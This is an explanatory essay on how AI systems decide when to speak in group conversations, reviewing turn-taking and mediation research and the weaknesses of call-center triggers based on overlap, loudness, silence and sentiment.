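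Recording a conversation may require consent even if the AI never speaks, and the rules depend on where the participants are. US federal law generally lets one participant record a conversation without telling the others, while California requires everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. In the EU, an employer needs a legal basis to process what its staff say, and data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to something their employer wants.

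Courts have also had to consider whether a company that supplies monitoring software is itself a listener. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers sued over a Google system that monitored their customer-service calls to other companies. They in effect accused Google of eavesdropping, while Google saw the system as a tool that its business customers were using. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let the case proceed, in part because Google was allegedly able to use the calls for its own purposes.

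Even when everyone in a conversation has validly agreed to a transcript, they have agreed only to let software listen, just as someone who accepts a court stenographer hasn't asked for the stenographer's opinion.

### Silence unless invited, or a duty to help?

The simplest policy would be for an AI to stay silent until someone asks it something. People can predict what it will do, and those who want help can usually ask. The policy also lets people talk more freely. If they know that the AI may comment on anything they say, they may stop thinking aloud, and even a correct and helpful remark reminds them that it is following every word.

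Another worry is the power held by whoever writes the trigger, who decides what counts as a problem in other people's conversations. A tactless colleague applies their idea of a good discussion to one meeting at a time, but a company could apply its own to millions of conversations, including many dinners like Tannen's.

If an AI waits for an invitation, it may not help some of the people who most need it, because they can't ask. Ruth can't ask if she can't get a turn to speak, and someone under threat may not be free to.

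An AI can also do harm by staying silent. Suppose the AI is taking the notes instead of Karl, and Tom says 21 March when the plan it has gives a different date. If it writes down Tom's date without comment, it has put the error on the record itself. Its duty to help comes from being asked to take notes, because people who ask for notes would reasonably be annoyed to learn that the note-taker had the right date all along. A duty to improve any conversation the AI can hear has no such basis.

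The best argument that an AI has a duty to speak up uninvited comes from emergencies. People rightly blame a bystander who could easily have saved someone and did nothing, and some countries make this a crime. German law punishes people who fail to help in an accident or common danger when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them. American law mostly imposes no such general duty. These laws apply only to people, and even the German one wouldn't justify interrupting an argument about testing. It also requires only what a person can reasonably do, and an AI may be able to do very little if an attacker can hear it.

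So the case for silence seems stronger for advice about how people should talk to each other, and much weaker when the AI is recording a mistake or someone's life is at risk. Letting people invite help in advance could close part of the remaining gap. Before the meeting, Ruth could privately ask the AI to raise a hand for her whenever she starts to speak and gets cut off. The AI would then be acting at her request and wouldn't have to guess what her silence meant. Someone who lives with a man she fears may not be able to do this, because he may check her settings too.

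## How do today's systems decide when to speak, and how well?

An AI has to choose when to speak even if everyone in the conversation has invited it to, and today's systems are not good at this. Without special training, language models tend to speak too early or too often, but training can make them too quiet. Several of the tests don't measure what the people in the conversation wanted, so the scores need careful reading.

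### From a timer to a decision

The simplest design replies after a fixed length of silence. *Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing voice assistants still treat each pause as a cue to speak. On the call with Ines, Tom, Ruth and Karl, an AI like this would start talking whenever anyone stopped to think.

A more careful system prompts a language model at each pause to decide whether to speak. The model receives the transcript so far, with each remark labeled by speaker, and outputs "speak" or "silent". In the version Bhagtani and colleagues tested, the model first decides whether it is an active participant in the current exchange or a bystander. It should speak if, for example, someone has asked it a question. As a bystander, it should stay silent if the last remark was meant for someone else or if it is in doubt.

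These rules are polite, but they would stop the AI from correcting Tom's date. Tom was talking to Ines, and nobody has spoken to the AI, so it is a bystander. The rules depend on whether the conversation has left room for the AI to speak, and hardly at all on whether it knows something useful.

### Scoring private thoughts

Inner Thoughts, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025, starts from what the AI might say. It has five stages:

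1. Trigger: a new message or a long pause sets the process going.
2. Retrieval: the system looks up anything in its memory that bears on the latest remark.
3. Thought formation: a language model writes several candidate thoughts, which nobody else sees.
4. Evaluation: the model rates how strong a reason it has to express each thought now. The criteria, such as relevance, come from interviews with 24 people about why they had spoken or held back in group chats.
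5. Participation: the system speaks if a thought scores highly enough and the moment is suitable.

*Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) adapted this design to Werewolf, a game in which players talk to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf. After each new message, or ten seconds of silence, the agent writes one quick reaction and three considered thoughts, then rates each from 1 to 5.

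The score that a considered thought needs depends on whose turn it is. If someone has addressed the agent, it always answers with its best thought. If the floor is open, the thought must score at least 4.0. If another player is expected to answer, it must score at least 4.3. This resembles the turn-taking rules of 1974, except that a good enough thought can override another person's right to the turn. (If no considered thought qualifies, the agent sometimes offers the quick reaction anyway, so that it doesn't go silent for too long.)

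Suppose the AI on the call rates "the plan says 12 March" at 4.2. It could mention the date once Tom has finished and the floor is open, but not while Ruth is supposed to be answering Ines.

All this processing takes time. The Werewolf agent calls a language model five times for each trigger. People who watched the games complained that players often ignored direct questions, and Tanaka and colleagues suspect that the agent was still preparing its answer when the conversation had moved on. They suggest a shorter process for when someone addresses the agent by name.

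### Keeping a record of the meeting

An AI can also miss an opening because it has lost track of the discussion. Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026), in *Speak for Me*, built a system called CAPA to stand in for someone who can't attend a meeting. It starts with a profile of the absent person and a briefing on points they may want to make. After every turn, it updates a record of:

- the current topic;
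- decisions made and questions still open;
- each participant's position;
- points that someone has already covered;
- who has the floor.

CAPA then checks the briefing against this record. It looks for a relevant point that nobody has made and considers whether someone else is better placed to speak. It either stays silent or chooses one specific point, which a separate module puts into words. Before each decision, it also predicts the next turn, and it later compares the prediction with what people said and corrects its record.

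In one test meeting, a group designing a remote control asked whether there were LEDs beneath the buttons. The absent designer's briefing included an unused point about where to put the LEDs, so CAPA suggested putting them around or inside the buttons. The real designer said almost the same thing in the next turn. A simpler system that had only the transcript and the briefing stayed silent.

Khan and colleagues replayed 137 recorded meetings, using the language model GPT-4o for both systems. The transcript-only system stayed silent at 51.4% of the absent person's openings, and CAPA at 2.5%. CAPA made the right point before it was too late at 52.2% of the openings, twice as often as the transcript-only system. At the remaining 45.3%, CAPA spoke but earned no credit, for example because it made a different point or spoke too late.

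The improvement seems to come from the record. In a smaller test on 20 meetings, Khan and colleagues removed the record and the step that corrects it, and gave the model a longer stretch of transcript instead. The share of points the model made in time fell by 22.4 percentage points.

Every CAPA test case centers on something the absent person had really said, so there was always a point to make. The results show that CAPA rarely misses a chance to speak, but they give much less evidence about whether it would stay quiet through a meeting where the absent person had nothing to add.

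*ProACT* has its agent look for a breakdown in the group's work before choosing between silence and a short message. With five language models, this led to fewer unnecessary interruptions than letting the model respond directly.

### Teaching a model to say nothing

A language model has to produce some output each time it runs, so *When2Speak*, like DiscussLLM before it, gives the model a symbol for silence. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, teaches the model when to use that symbol. Each example pairs the last eight messages with the correct choice, to speak or stay silent. All the conversations are synthetic, and speaking is the correct choice at about 14% of the turns.

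A system can err by stepping in when no help was needed (a false alarm) or by staying silent when it was (a miss). The table shows both errors for the model Llama 3.1 8B at three stages of training. The last two columns are estimates for 100 turns, 14 of which call for the AI to speak.

| Version | Openings missed | False alarms on turns that called for silence | Useful remarks | Unneeded remarks |
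|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 12.8% | 73.1% | 12 | 63 |
| After fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.4% | 7 | 4 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 18.6% | 22.7% | 11 | 20 |

Fine-tuning made the model too quiet because it treated speaking at the wrong time and missing a chance to speak as equally bad. Silence was the right answer about six times out of seven, so it was the safest guess. After fine-tuning, a model with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion still missed 48.8% of its chances to speak.

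Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a score for each, corrected some of this. The researchers trained on equal numbers of speaking and silent turns, because otherwise the model soon stopped speaking altogether. The resulting model missed 18.6% of openings, compared with 52.1% for the quieter version. But a group might easily prefer the quieter version, because nearly two thirds of the new model's remarks were unneeded.

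### The test with 120,160 decisions

*When2Speak* relies on invented conversations. Bhagtani and colleagues instead made a test from transcripts of about 100 hours of design meetings, the television series *Friends*, and companies' earnings calls. After each remark, they picked a participant who was not speaking and asked whether that person should speak next. This gave them 120,160 decision points in four categories:

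- Someone addresses the person directly, and the person speaks next (24,307).
- Nobody addresses the person, but they are part of the exchange and speak next (35,089).
- The person is not involved and stays silent (22,207).
- The person is mentioned or involved, but doesn't speak next (38,557).

Eight language models were tested with written instructions and no special training. Their score was balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model is right when the answer is "speak" and how often it is right when the answer is "silent". A model that always spoke would get 50%, as would a coin toss.

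Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best untrained model on all three sets of transcripts. Bhagtani and colleagues then fine-tuned the six smaller models whose weights are public:

| Transcripts | Decision points | Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design meetings | 11,900 | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| *Friends* | 8,970 | 60.5% | 72.5% |
| Earnings calls | 99,290 | 64.5% | 69.3% |

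Mistral 7B, a small model, improved from 48.9% to 72.3% on the design meetings. Most of the gains came from learning to stay silent. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, hardly improved.

Three people also tried 360 of the *Friends* decisions. Their balanced accuracy averaged 63.75%. They agreed with each other only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They did worst in the fourth category, where they were right 28% of the time.

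Bhagtani and colleagues conclude that untrained models fail at this task. But on *Friends*, Gemini matched the human annotators almost exactly in the first category and did slightly better than them in the other three. Since the annotators did no better than Gemini, the models' poor results may be partly due to flaws in the answers used to score them.

### Who spoke next is not always who should have

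In this test, the correct answer is "speak" if the person spoke next and "silent" otherwise. In one *Friends* scene, Chandler tells Joey to "get there faster" as Joey slowly works something out. Joey gasps, and Chandler carries on talking. The correct answer for Joey is "silent", even though Chandler addressed him by name and he could reasonably have replied.

In the invented meeting, this method would count everything that went wrong as correct. Ruth said nothing for five minutes, so the correct answer for her would be "silent" after every remark. The same would go for Karl, who failed to correct the date. A model trained on such meetings would learn to imitate people who are shut out or not paying attention.

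Tests of how well a model predicts the next speaker involve a lot of luck, because models can rarely tell who will speak when anyone could. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the older model GPT-3.5 to name the next speaker in group chats, and it was right 26.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 81% when it could answer "anyone" for remarks addressed to the whole group.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to justify these accidents. Bhagtani and colleagues gave another model the correct answer, had it write a one-sentence reason, and used these reasons in some of their training. In the scene with Joey, the reason is that he reacts without words and lets Chandler continue, which nobody could have known beforehand. Adding such reasons raised one model's plain accuracy on *Friends* from 63.6% to 70.8%, but this shows only that the reasons helped it predict the script.

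### Why the same model can be too eager or too quiet

Qwen3-8B, a small language model, behaved in opposite ways in two of these tests. With the instructions in *When2Speak*, it stayed silent at every turn. In the test by Bhagtani and colleagues, it chose to speak in about 94% of the fourth-category cases from *Friends*, where it should have stayed silent. So a language model doesn't necessarily have a fixed tendency to talk too much or too little.

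The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Bhagtani and colleagues ask the model to play one of the people in the conversation, and they list nine situations in which it should speak and four in which it should stay silent. In *When2Speak*, the model plays an AI among humans and is told to show restraint. Most models not trained for this task still interrupted too often, perhaps because their makers had trained them to answer every message.

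Training also biases a model's decision to speak. The *When2Speak* models were trained on conversations in which silence was usually right, so they lean toward silence. Bhagtani and colleagues trained on equal numbers of examples from each of their four categories, so their training data favored silence less.

The tests also differ in which errors they can detect. Every case in the CAPA study contained an opening, so staying silent throughout was always wrong, and the results can't establish that a system is too quiet overall. The study did show a weakness in the transcript-only system, which responded when someone said its name but missed openings that nobody announced. The system also held back points because the topic had already come up, even if no one had made that particular point.

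A developer who read only one of these studies might therefore fix the wrong problem. Telling a model to speak less could help if it talks too much, but the same instruction could completely silence Qwen3-8B, which already speaks rarely if at all.

### Mediators in simulated disputes

Another kind of test measures whether people end up closer to agreement after the AI steps in. Because real disputes are slow and private, researchers mostly use language models to simulate the people too.

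*ProMediate* uses six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, such as a contract dispute between a drug company and a health insurer. It compares having no mediator with two kinds of AI mediator. The generic one follows simple instructions about when and how to speak. The "social" one looks for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication, rates how urgently they need attention, and speaks if the rating is high enough.

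The social mediator helped most when the parties were competing hard. With it, agreement rose by 10.65 percentage points over the conversation, compared with 7.01 with the generic mediator and 6.83 with none. When the parties were avoiding conflict, agreement rose most without a mediator, by 17.49 points, compared with 14.31 with the generic mediator and 13.25 with the social one. Each figure averages only 30 conversations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the parties avoiding conflict had been settling the easier topics first, and a mediator could well have interfered.

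Responding faster didn't always produce better results. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 was the quickest of three models to respond and raised agreement by 4.71 points, while the slowest, o4-mini, raised it by 9.34.

Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They based 40 scenarios on real disputes, from hospital closures to international conflicts, and kept only those in which the simulated parties failed three times to agree without help. They then varied the parties' emotions, culture, strategy, number and shared history. Each of eight mediators took part in 600 conversations and could speak after any party's turn.

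Their main measure, consensus gain, is the share of the remaining disagreement that a mediator removes, compared with having no mediator. Timeliness measures how soon the mediator speaks after agreement drops, with 100 for an immediate response. Six of the eight show the pattern:

| Mediator | Turns after which it spoke | Timeliness | Consensus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.6% | 79.9 | 34.4 |
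| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.6% | 80.9 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.1% | 75.8 | 31.9 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 14.6% | 72.0 | 20.4 |
| Solar Pro 3 | 32.3% | 84.6 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 84.6 | 15.7 |

The two mediators that intervened most readily had the best timeliness scores and the lowest consensus gains. A mediator that spoke after every turn would get an excellent timeliness score without following the dispute, which makes this result less surprising. Timeliness was also the least reliable measure. When Yun and colleagues replaced the language model that did the scoring, the new timeliness scores agreed only weakly with the original ones.

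Speaking less might not have made Solar Pro 3 a better mediator, since Nemotron spoke least and did almost as badly. What a mediator says probably matters more than how often it speaks. The best time to speak also varied. Early remarks helped most when the parties were competitive or emotional, before positions had hardened. Later remarks helped most in disputes with three parties or a long history, when there was more to summarize.

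All these mediators have an easier job than an AI on a call. Oh and colleagues observe that a text-based system effectively gives the agent its turn. The simulated parties wait while the agent writes, whereas Ines and Tom would keep talking.

### Finding the turn where a conflict begins

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify when to mediate between people from different cultures. In one example, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbor. Six models each read 158 ten-turn dialogues and picked the turn at which a mediator should step in. The correct answer was the turn where the conflict began, which was always one of turns three through eight.

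The six models chose the correct turn in 11.3% to 35.8% of the dialogues. Two did worse than random guessing among the six candidate turns, which would be right 16.7% of the time. Five of the models mostly chose too early, and tended to pick turns two to four regardless of where the conflict was. The turns they chose usually contained fewer signs of conflict, such as "that's just wrong", than the rest of the dialogue. Only 12.6% of the sixth model's choices (Llama 3.1 8B) were too early. Asking the models to reason step by step made five of the six less accurate.

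Fine-tuning then raised three small models to between 91.8% and 98.1%, even though they had to decide after each turn without seeing the rest of the dialogue. These scores are impressive, but they may depend more on how the dialogues were made than on an ability to recognize conflict. A language model wrote all the dialogues, in English. Two simulated speakers chatted about neutral subjects until, at a randomly chosen turn, the software instructed them to disagree. A model could score well by learning to recognize that sudden change, which doesn't occur in Ines and Tom's argument.

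The setup also made remarks that came too early seem to improve the speakers' attitudes more than well-timed ones did. If an untrained model spoke too soon, the software never inserted the conflict, and the speakers carried on peacefully. Lee and colleagues therefore compared only the well-timed remarks, which improved with fine-tuning.

The untrained models, which included Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also old by the time the study appeared in September 2026. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

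### Newer models still speak too early

A study from October 2026 by Wang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, without assuming that whoever spoke next was the right one to speak. The study had 89 people hold 35 typed group chats about research or about plans such as a trip. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 messages that an AI could usefully have contributed, and marked the best place in the chat for each one and the range of turns in which it would have been acceptable.

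Fifteen models then had to place these messages. When they could read the whole chat first, they picked a turn that at least one participant considered ideal 57.8% of the time. When they saw the chat one turn at a time and had to commit, as a live system would, the rate fell to 19.0%. Of their live choices, 46.4% came before any participant would have accepted the message, and only 1.0% came too late. Letting the models see five turns ahead raised the live rate only to 22.4%.

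People who hadn't taken part in the chats also found the live task hard. They chose an ideal turn 23.7% of the time and were too early 39.7% of the time. They did better than the models' average but worse than the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which chose an ideal turn 32.8% of the time.

In the live task, anyone is likely to speak too early, because the first "yes" is final. Suppose the best moment is 20 turns away and a system correctly stays silent 95% of the time at each turn before it. It will still speak too early about 64% of the time. A real AI in a long meeting faces the same problem, although it can speak again later.

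The participants also thought that nearly all the messages belonged somewhere in the chat, so the study is a good test of when to say something useful but not of whether to speak at all.

The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. In about 93% of their justifications for speaking, the models cited only the message's relevance to the current turn. In about one in 700, they considered waiting for a better moment. An AI that reasoned this way would correct Tom as soon as he said "21 March".

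## What goes wrong when overlap, loudness or silence is the trigger?

The models in those tests read what people were saying, but other software reacts to simpler signals. Cogito, a program that coaches call-center agents during their calls, can warn them about "frequent overlaps", according to Best Practice AI's *Humana achieves 28 percent increase in customer satisfaction*. Microsoft announced a "speaker coach" for Teams that would notify people who interrupt others, according to The Register's *Microsoft adds hybrid meeting features to Teams, including interruption-detecting AI* (2021). Overlap, loudness, silence and several other signals are attractive triggers because software can measure them easily, but each fails in a different way.

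### Counting overlaps

Designers mostly use an overlap count as a proxy for hostility or poor listening, but it can easily fail when people are getting on well. Field reports in *Technologists Are Creating Artificial Intelligence to Help Us Tap Into Our Humanity* that Cogito once flagged an agent at the insurer MetLife and a customer for talking over each other while they were laughing together.

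Laughter is a fairly small part of the problem. Fu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Meeting Inclusiveness using Speech Interruption Analysis*, had crowdworkers and experts at Microsoft sort about 40,000 overlaps from recorded meetings:

| What the second person was doing | Share of overlaps |
|---|---|
| Backchannel (a listener's "uh-huh" or "yeah") | 46% |
| Interrupting successfully | 32% |
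| Trying to interrupt and failing | 12% |
| Laughing | 9% |
| Making some other sound, such as clearing their throat | 1% |

In more than half of the overlaps, the second person wasn't trying to take the turn. If Ines and Tom's eleven overlaps followed the same pattern, about six would be harmless.

The number of backchannels also depends on the language. Roy, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *IndicFDB*, measured them in long turns from conversations in ten languages spoken in India. The rate ranged from 4.2 a minute in Indian English to 5.9 in Kannada. They selected turns with at least one backchannel, so these rates are probably higher than in conversation generally. But if a trigger were set at ten overlaps a minute, a Kannada listener's polite backchannels alone could account for more than half of that number.

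An overlap counter also misses every interruption that happens in a pause. In *The Impact of Background Speech on Interruption Detection in Collaborative Groups*, Bradford, Krishnaswamy and Blanchard (2025) studied ten groups of three people solving a puzzle with blocks and a scale. Of the 378 utterances that human coders labeled as interruptions, 103 didn't overlap with anyone. In one case, a participant said "Yeah, it's..." and paused, and another interrupted with "It's pretty far to the right side".

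According to Cogito's *Researchers Identify Nine Types of Human Interruptions in Conversations*, starting to speak in someone's pause can seem as hostile as talking over them. Margaret Thatcher often seemed to interrupt because she replied unusually fast, although she rarely spoke at the same time as the other person.

On a video call, people may not hear the same overlaps, because sound arrives with a delay. Margariti, Rintel and colleagues (2022), in *Automated mapping of competitive and collaborative overlapping talk in video meetings*, estimated this delay at about 0.24 seconds by clapping in turn on a Teams call while recording themselves on their phones. An overlap shorter than that in the transcript might have been a gap for one of the speakers, so they discarded all overlaps and gaps below this length, which made up 9% of their data.

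Background voices cause much larger errors. Bradford and colleagues tested a rule that treats every overlap as an interruption. Its F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.819 when they applied the rule to one group at a time. When they aligned the timings as if all ten groups were talking in one classroom, the score fell to 0.524, slightly worse than random guessing. Software that gets a separate audio track from each caller avoids most of these errors, unless Ines and Tom are sharing a microphone or Karl's family is talking behind him.

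### Counting interruptions

Counting only interruptions seems a better proxy for rudeness or dominance than counting all overlap, but the software first has to distinguish interruptions from "uh-huhs". Much of the research on this concerns voice assistants, which should stop talking when a user interrupts but carry on if the user only murmurs agreement.

*Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on real conversations in English and Chinese. The simplest, which treated any speech as an interruption, had a false interruption rate of 90.6% in English and 91.5% in Chinese. It also reacted to 39.2% of the clips containing only background noise or near silence, such as rain, typing or breathing.

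Newer detectors do better. LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling* describes one that rejects 51% of the interruptions reported by simple speech detection. Given half a second of overlapping speech, it found every real interruption in LiveKit's test, but 14% of the interruptions it reported were false alarms.

Even a perfect detector would count interruptions that help. If Tom can't think of a testing tool's name and Ines supplies it before he has finished, the count goes up by one. The detector would also miss the harm a single interruption can do. If Tom cuts Ruth off once, early in the meeting, and she decides not to try again, the count stays at one however badly she wants to speak.

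### A calculation from Li's figures

The problem with counting helpful and unhelpful interruptions together is easier to see with numbers. Li's study of students acting out visits to the doctor gives separate rates for the two kinds, so we can work out what a simple counter would have recorded:

| | Chinese pairs | Canadian pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative interruptions | 13.41 | 4.04 |
| Intrusive interruptions | 3.68 | 6.93 |
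| Total | 17.09 | 10.97 |
| Intrusive share of the total | 22% | 63% |
| Total if intrusive interruptions doubled | 20.77 | 17.90 |
| Rise in the total | 22% | 63% |

If the trigger were a total rate of 14, the software would flag the average Chinese pair but not the average Canadian pair, even though the Chinese pairs' intrusive rate was about half that of the Canadian pairs.

Giving each group its own baseline, so that the software compares Chinese pairs only with other Chinese pairs, would not fully solve the problem. Suppose intrusive interruptions then doubled in both groups while cooperative ones stayed the same. Total interruptions would rise by 22% in the Chinese pairs and 63% in the Canadian pairs. A trigger set at 40% above the baseline would catch the change only in the Canadian pairs.

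The designers could lower the trigger to 20% above the baseline, which would catch both. But it would also go off if the Chinese pairs made more cooperative interruptions, since a 27% increase in those would raise the total by about as much as doubling the intrusive ones. The cooperative rate also varied widely among Li's Chinese pairs, with a standard deviation of 9.38, while doubling the intrusive rate adds only 3.68.

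The calculation uses averages from ten pairs of students in each group, so it illustrates the problem with counting interruptions but doesn't estimate how any population talks. The same problem would appear in any two groups with different mixes of helpful and intrusive interruptions. A separate baseline for each group wouldn't fix it, because the total would still combine helpful and intrusive interruptions, which call for opposite responses.

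### Counting failed attempts to speak

Fu and colleagues built a detector for failed interruptions, in which someone tries to take the turn and doesn't get it. A failed interruption is closer to a reason for helping than overlap, loudness or silence is. Microsoft could use the detector to suggest that Ruth raise her virtual hand.

The detector analyzes the five seconds after an overlap begins. It caught 51% of failed interruptions when Fu and colleagues set it to give false alarms for no more than 1% of other overlaps. They had observed about 40 overlaps in a typical half-hour meeting of four people, and about 10% of overlaps are failed interruptions. At those rates, the detector would catch about two of the four failed interruptions in each meeting and give a false alarm in roughly every third meeting, which is far better than an overlap counter could do. Microsoft researchers later raised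 the share caught to 68%, partly by training on more recordings.

In one analysis of 250 failed interruptions, the detector mistook 47 for backchannels, which is understandable because both are short and the other person keeps talking. It also mistook 19 for successful interruptions. These errors occurred even though the conditions were favorable, with everyone speaking English, wearing a headset and having their own audio track.

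The detector also works only when someone audibly tries to speak. If Ruth has given up, or unmutes her microphone and mutes it again without a word, there is no overlap to analyze.

### Loudness and pitch

A raised voice can signal anger, and according to Best Practice AI, Cogito treats a steady rise in a customer's pitch as a sign of agitation. But Schegloff showed that people talking at once often get louder and higher just to keep the turn. A loudness trigger would have gone off when Dick was nearly shouting his centipede joke and his daughter was trying to reassure her mother. It would miss someone who says "you know what happens if you tell them" in a quiet, level voice.

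People's ordinary voices also differ. For *AI in the Workplace Is Already Here*, Bannon (2023) interviewed Lise Hildebrand Stern, who has tinnitus, speaks in a monotone, and took calls for the cable company Spectrum. Her automated scores kept falling, though a supervisor who listened to her calls said she seemed to be doing a really good job. Spectrum's parent company says the software doesn't score pitch or tone, so her voice may not have been the cause.

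Two companies that tried measuring pitch and tone provide better evidence against doing so. Nice, which makes software for analyzing calls, told Bannon that it had dropped these measurements because they "fail to add meaningful value". Comcast, one of its customers, turned them off because they didn't make its employee scores more accurate. Neither company had an obvious reason to play down a feature it had wanted to use.

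Loudness is more useful for the narrower task of finding interruptions. When Bradford and colleagues trained software to do this, loudness was consistently among the most informative features of the sound. Someone who wants to take a turn probably has to speak up, even if they aren't angry.

### Share of talking time

Software that adds up how long each person talks usually treats a large share as dominance and a small one as exclusion. In one meeting that Margariti and colleagues analyzed, one person talked for much longer than the others. The researchers guessed that this person was giving a presentation, and the participants confirmed it. A trigger based on talking time would have mistaken the presentation for dominance.

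Equal shares of speaking time can also hide a problem. Ruth might talk for a quarter of the meeting but spend all of it answering Tom's questions about weekend work, and never get to explain what went wrong in Friday's tests. In the original example, she spoke often for ten minutes and then said nothing for five, yet her share of the whole fifteen minutes could look normal.

The measurement also depends on knowing who is speaking. If Ines and Tom join from the same room and the software takes them for one person, that person will seem to dominate the call.

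### Length of silence

Designers can treat silence as a sign of several things, such as the end of a turn, confusion or a loss of interest. Conor Sprouls, a MetLife agent, received several Cogito alerts for being slow to respond on a single call. He told Field that this isn't unusual when he is looking for documents on somebody's claim. Margariti and colleagues found some long silences in their meetings, but concluded that they couldn't tell from the timing of the turns whether the cause was technical or social, or whether the silence was good or bad for the meeting.

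Voice assistants can also mistake a short pause for the end of a turn. Roy and colleagues tested them on recordings of people who paused for between half a second and a second and a half before continuing. OpenAI's GPT Live wrongly took over in 26% of the Tamil recordings and 76% of the Bengali ones. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live waited through every pause in all ten languages, but when people had finished, it took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds to reply, compared with about 0.3 seconds for the human listeners in those recordings.

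None of the seven assistants both replied within a second on average and waited through more than about 90% of the pauses. This doesn't matter much if the AI only has to post a date in the chat, because it can wait. But if it has to speak aloud between Ines and Tom, it can't wait as long, because one of them will probably have started talking again.

A trigger that waits for the whole group to fall silent would also miss Ruth, because Ines and Tom talk throughout her five minutes of silence. A separate timer for each person would detect that Ruth had gone quiet, but it would also flag Karl, who may be happy typing his notes.

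### Negative wording and inferred emotion

Sentiment analysis scores a conversation as positive, negative or neutral. Companies use it as a proxy for how people feel, and some versions analyze the voice as well as the words. If Ruth says "the tests failed badly on Friday", her words are negative, but she is only doing her job and doesn't need calming down.

Software can also miss anger that is obvious to a person. HomeServe, which sells home-repair insurance, has an AI called Charlie that identifies for human agents why a customer is calling. In one case Bannon reports, Charlie identified a caller as wanting to enroll in a repair plan, when in fact the man's water pipe had burst and he was livid. When the agent, Johnathan Bragg, repeated the software's suggestion, the man exploded.

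Transcription errors can mislead any system that relies on words. At HomeServe's British office, the software kept failing to send calls to the water-line repair department because it mistook "leak" for "lake" in British accents. Programmers fixed this easily after a data scientist noticed it. An AI with the same weakness on the project call might transcribe a word incorrectly and then score Ruth's mood using something she didn't say.

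A Filipino accent may also have affected a former Comcast agent's scores. She had ranked among the top 100 agents for four straight years. After the company introduced AI scoring, she fell below the required level, although her supervisor said she was using the right words. Comcast says the scores come from words and phrases in the transcripts. Her accent could still have affected them, since the software has to recognize the words first, but one agent's case can't establish the cause.

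### What happens when people know what counts

People change how they talk once they know what the software measures. Chasity Miller, a Comcast agent with exceptionally high scores, told Bannon that she could insult a customer and the AI would still score her well if her pitch rose at the end of the sentence. Her supervisor had told her that the system measured tone, though Comcast says the system no longer does. She also used words that it rewarded, such as "ambassador" and "superfast". She didn't think her scores meant she performed better than her colleagues.

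Pressure from managers encourages agents to focus on stopping alerts. Santa Clara University's *sentio ergo sum* cites a 2019 *New York Times* report on Cogito at MetLife, where supervisors could see a tally of each agent's alerts. Some agents said they had struggled to figure out how to stop the "empathy" alert. An agent who discovers which phrases stop it will probably keep using them, whether or not customers find them comforting.

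Sometimes the change is an improvement. Another MetLife agent used to slouch at the end of the day, which made his voice weaker. When Cogito showed him a coffee cup, its symbol for low energy, he sat up and spoke more energetically. He may have been just as tired, but customers heard a livelier voice, which is what the company wanted.

In the invented meeting, Tom could avoid triggering an overlap counter by cutting Ines off when she took a breath. Karl might stop saying "uh-huh" to avoid being counted, leaving Ines less sure whether he was following. If the software measured talking time, someone might ask Ruth a pointless question to raise her share. The designers would see fewer overlaps or more equal shares and might conclude that their AI was working. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it.

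Keeping the rules secret makes them harder to exploit, but can leave the people being scored unable to improve or to show that the software is wrong. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a survey of more than 700 workers in British call centers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices constantly recorded, usually with sentiment analysis. Union representatives said these scores can affect the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. Some workers had seen their scores drop and couldn't find out why. The representatives suspected that accents and neurodiversity might affect the scores, but couldn't check.

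### Do the remedies work?

Baselines work better for individuals than for groups. Rosalind Picard, who studies emotion and computing at MIT, told Field that Cogito compares an agent's voice both with how that agent usually sounds and with other people at the company. Only the first comparison is fair to someone who always speaks in a monotone. Companies can also adjust the triggers for each team. NICE CXone's *Real-Time Interaction Guidance*, for example, lets them choose which behaviors to monitor and set up different profiles. A team that enjoys talking over each other could turn off the overlap alert.

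Any baseline treats whatever usually happens as acceptable. If Ruth has barely managed to speak in the last ten meetings, five minutes of silence will be normal for her. A baseline taken from a group that bullies one of its members would make the bullying count as normal too. A group that has just met has no baseline.

Checking how people respond after someone starts to speak is more promising, because it helps to separate welcome interruptions from unwelcome ones. Fu and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they removed the other participants' audio, their detector caught only 38% of failed interruptions instead of 51%, and it mistook 35 of the 250 for successful ones, up from 19. The software has to wait a few seconds for the response, which is usually a minor drawback. The bigger problem is that people may hide their annoyance.

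Combining several cues helps only if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose three alarms each go off in 10% of harmless conversations. If their errors were unrelated, all three would go off in only 0.1% of them. But overlap, loudness and pitch all rise when friends are enjoying an argument, so the alarms would often go off in the same harmless conversations, and requiring all three might produce nearly as many false alarms as using one. It would also miss more real trouble, such as a quiet threat.

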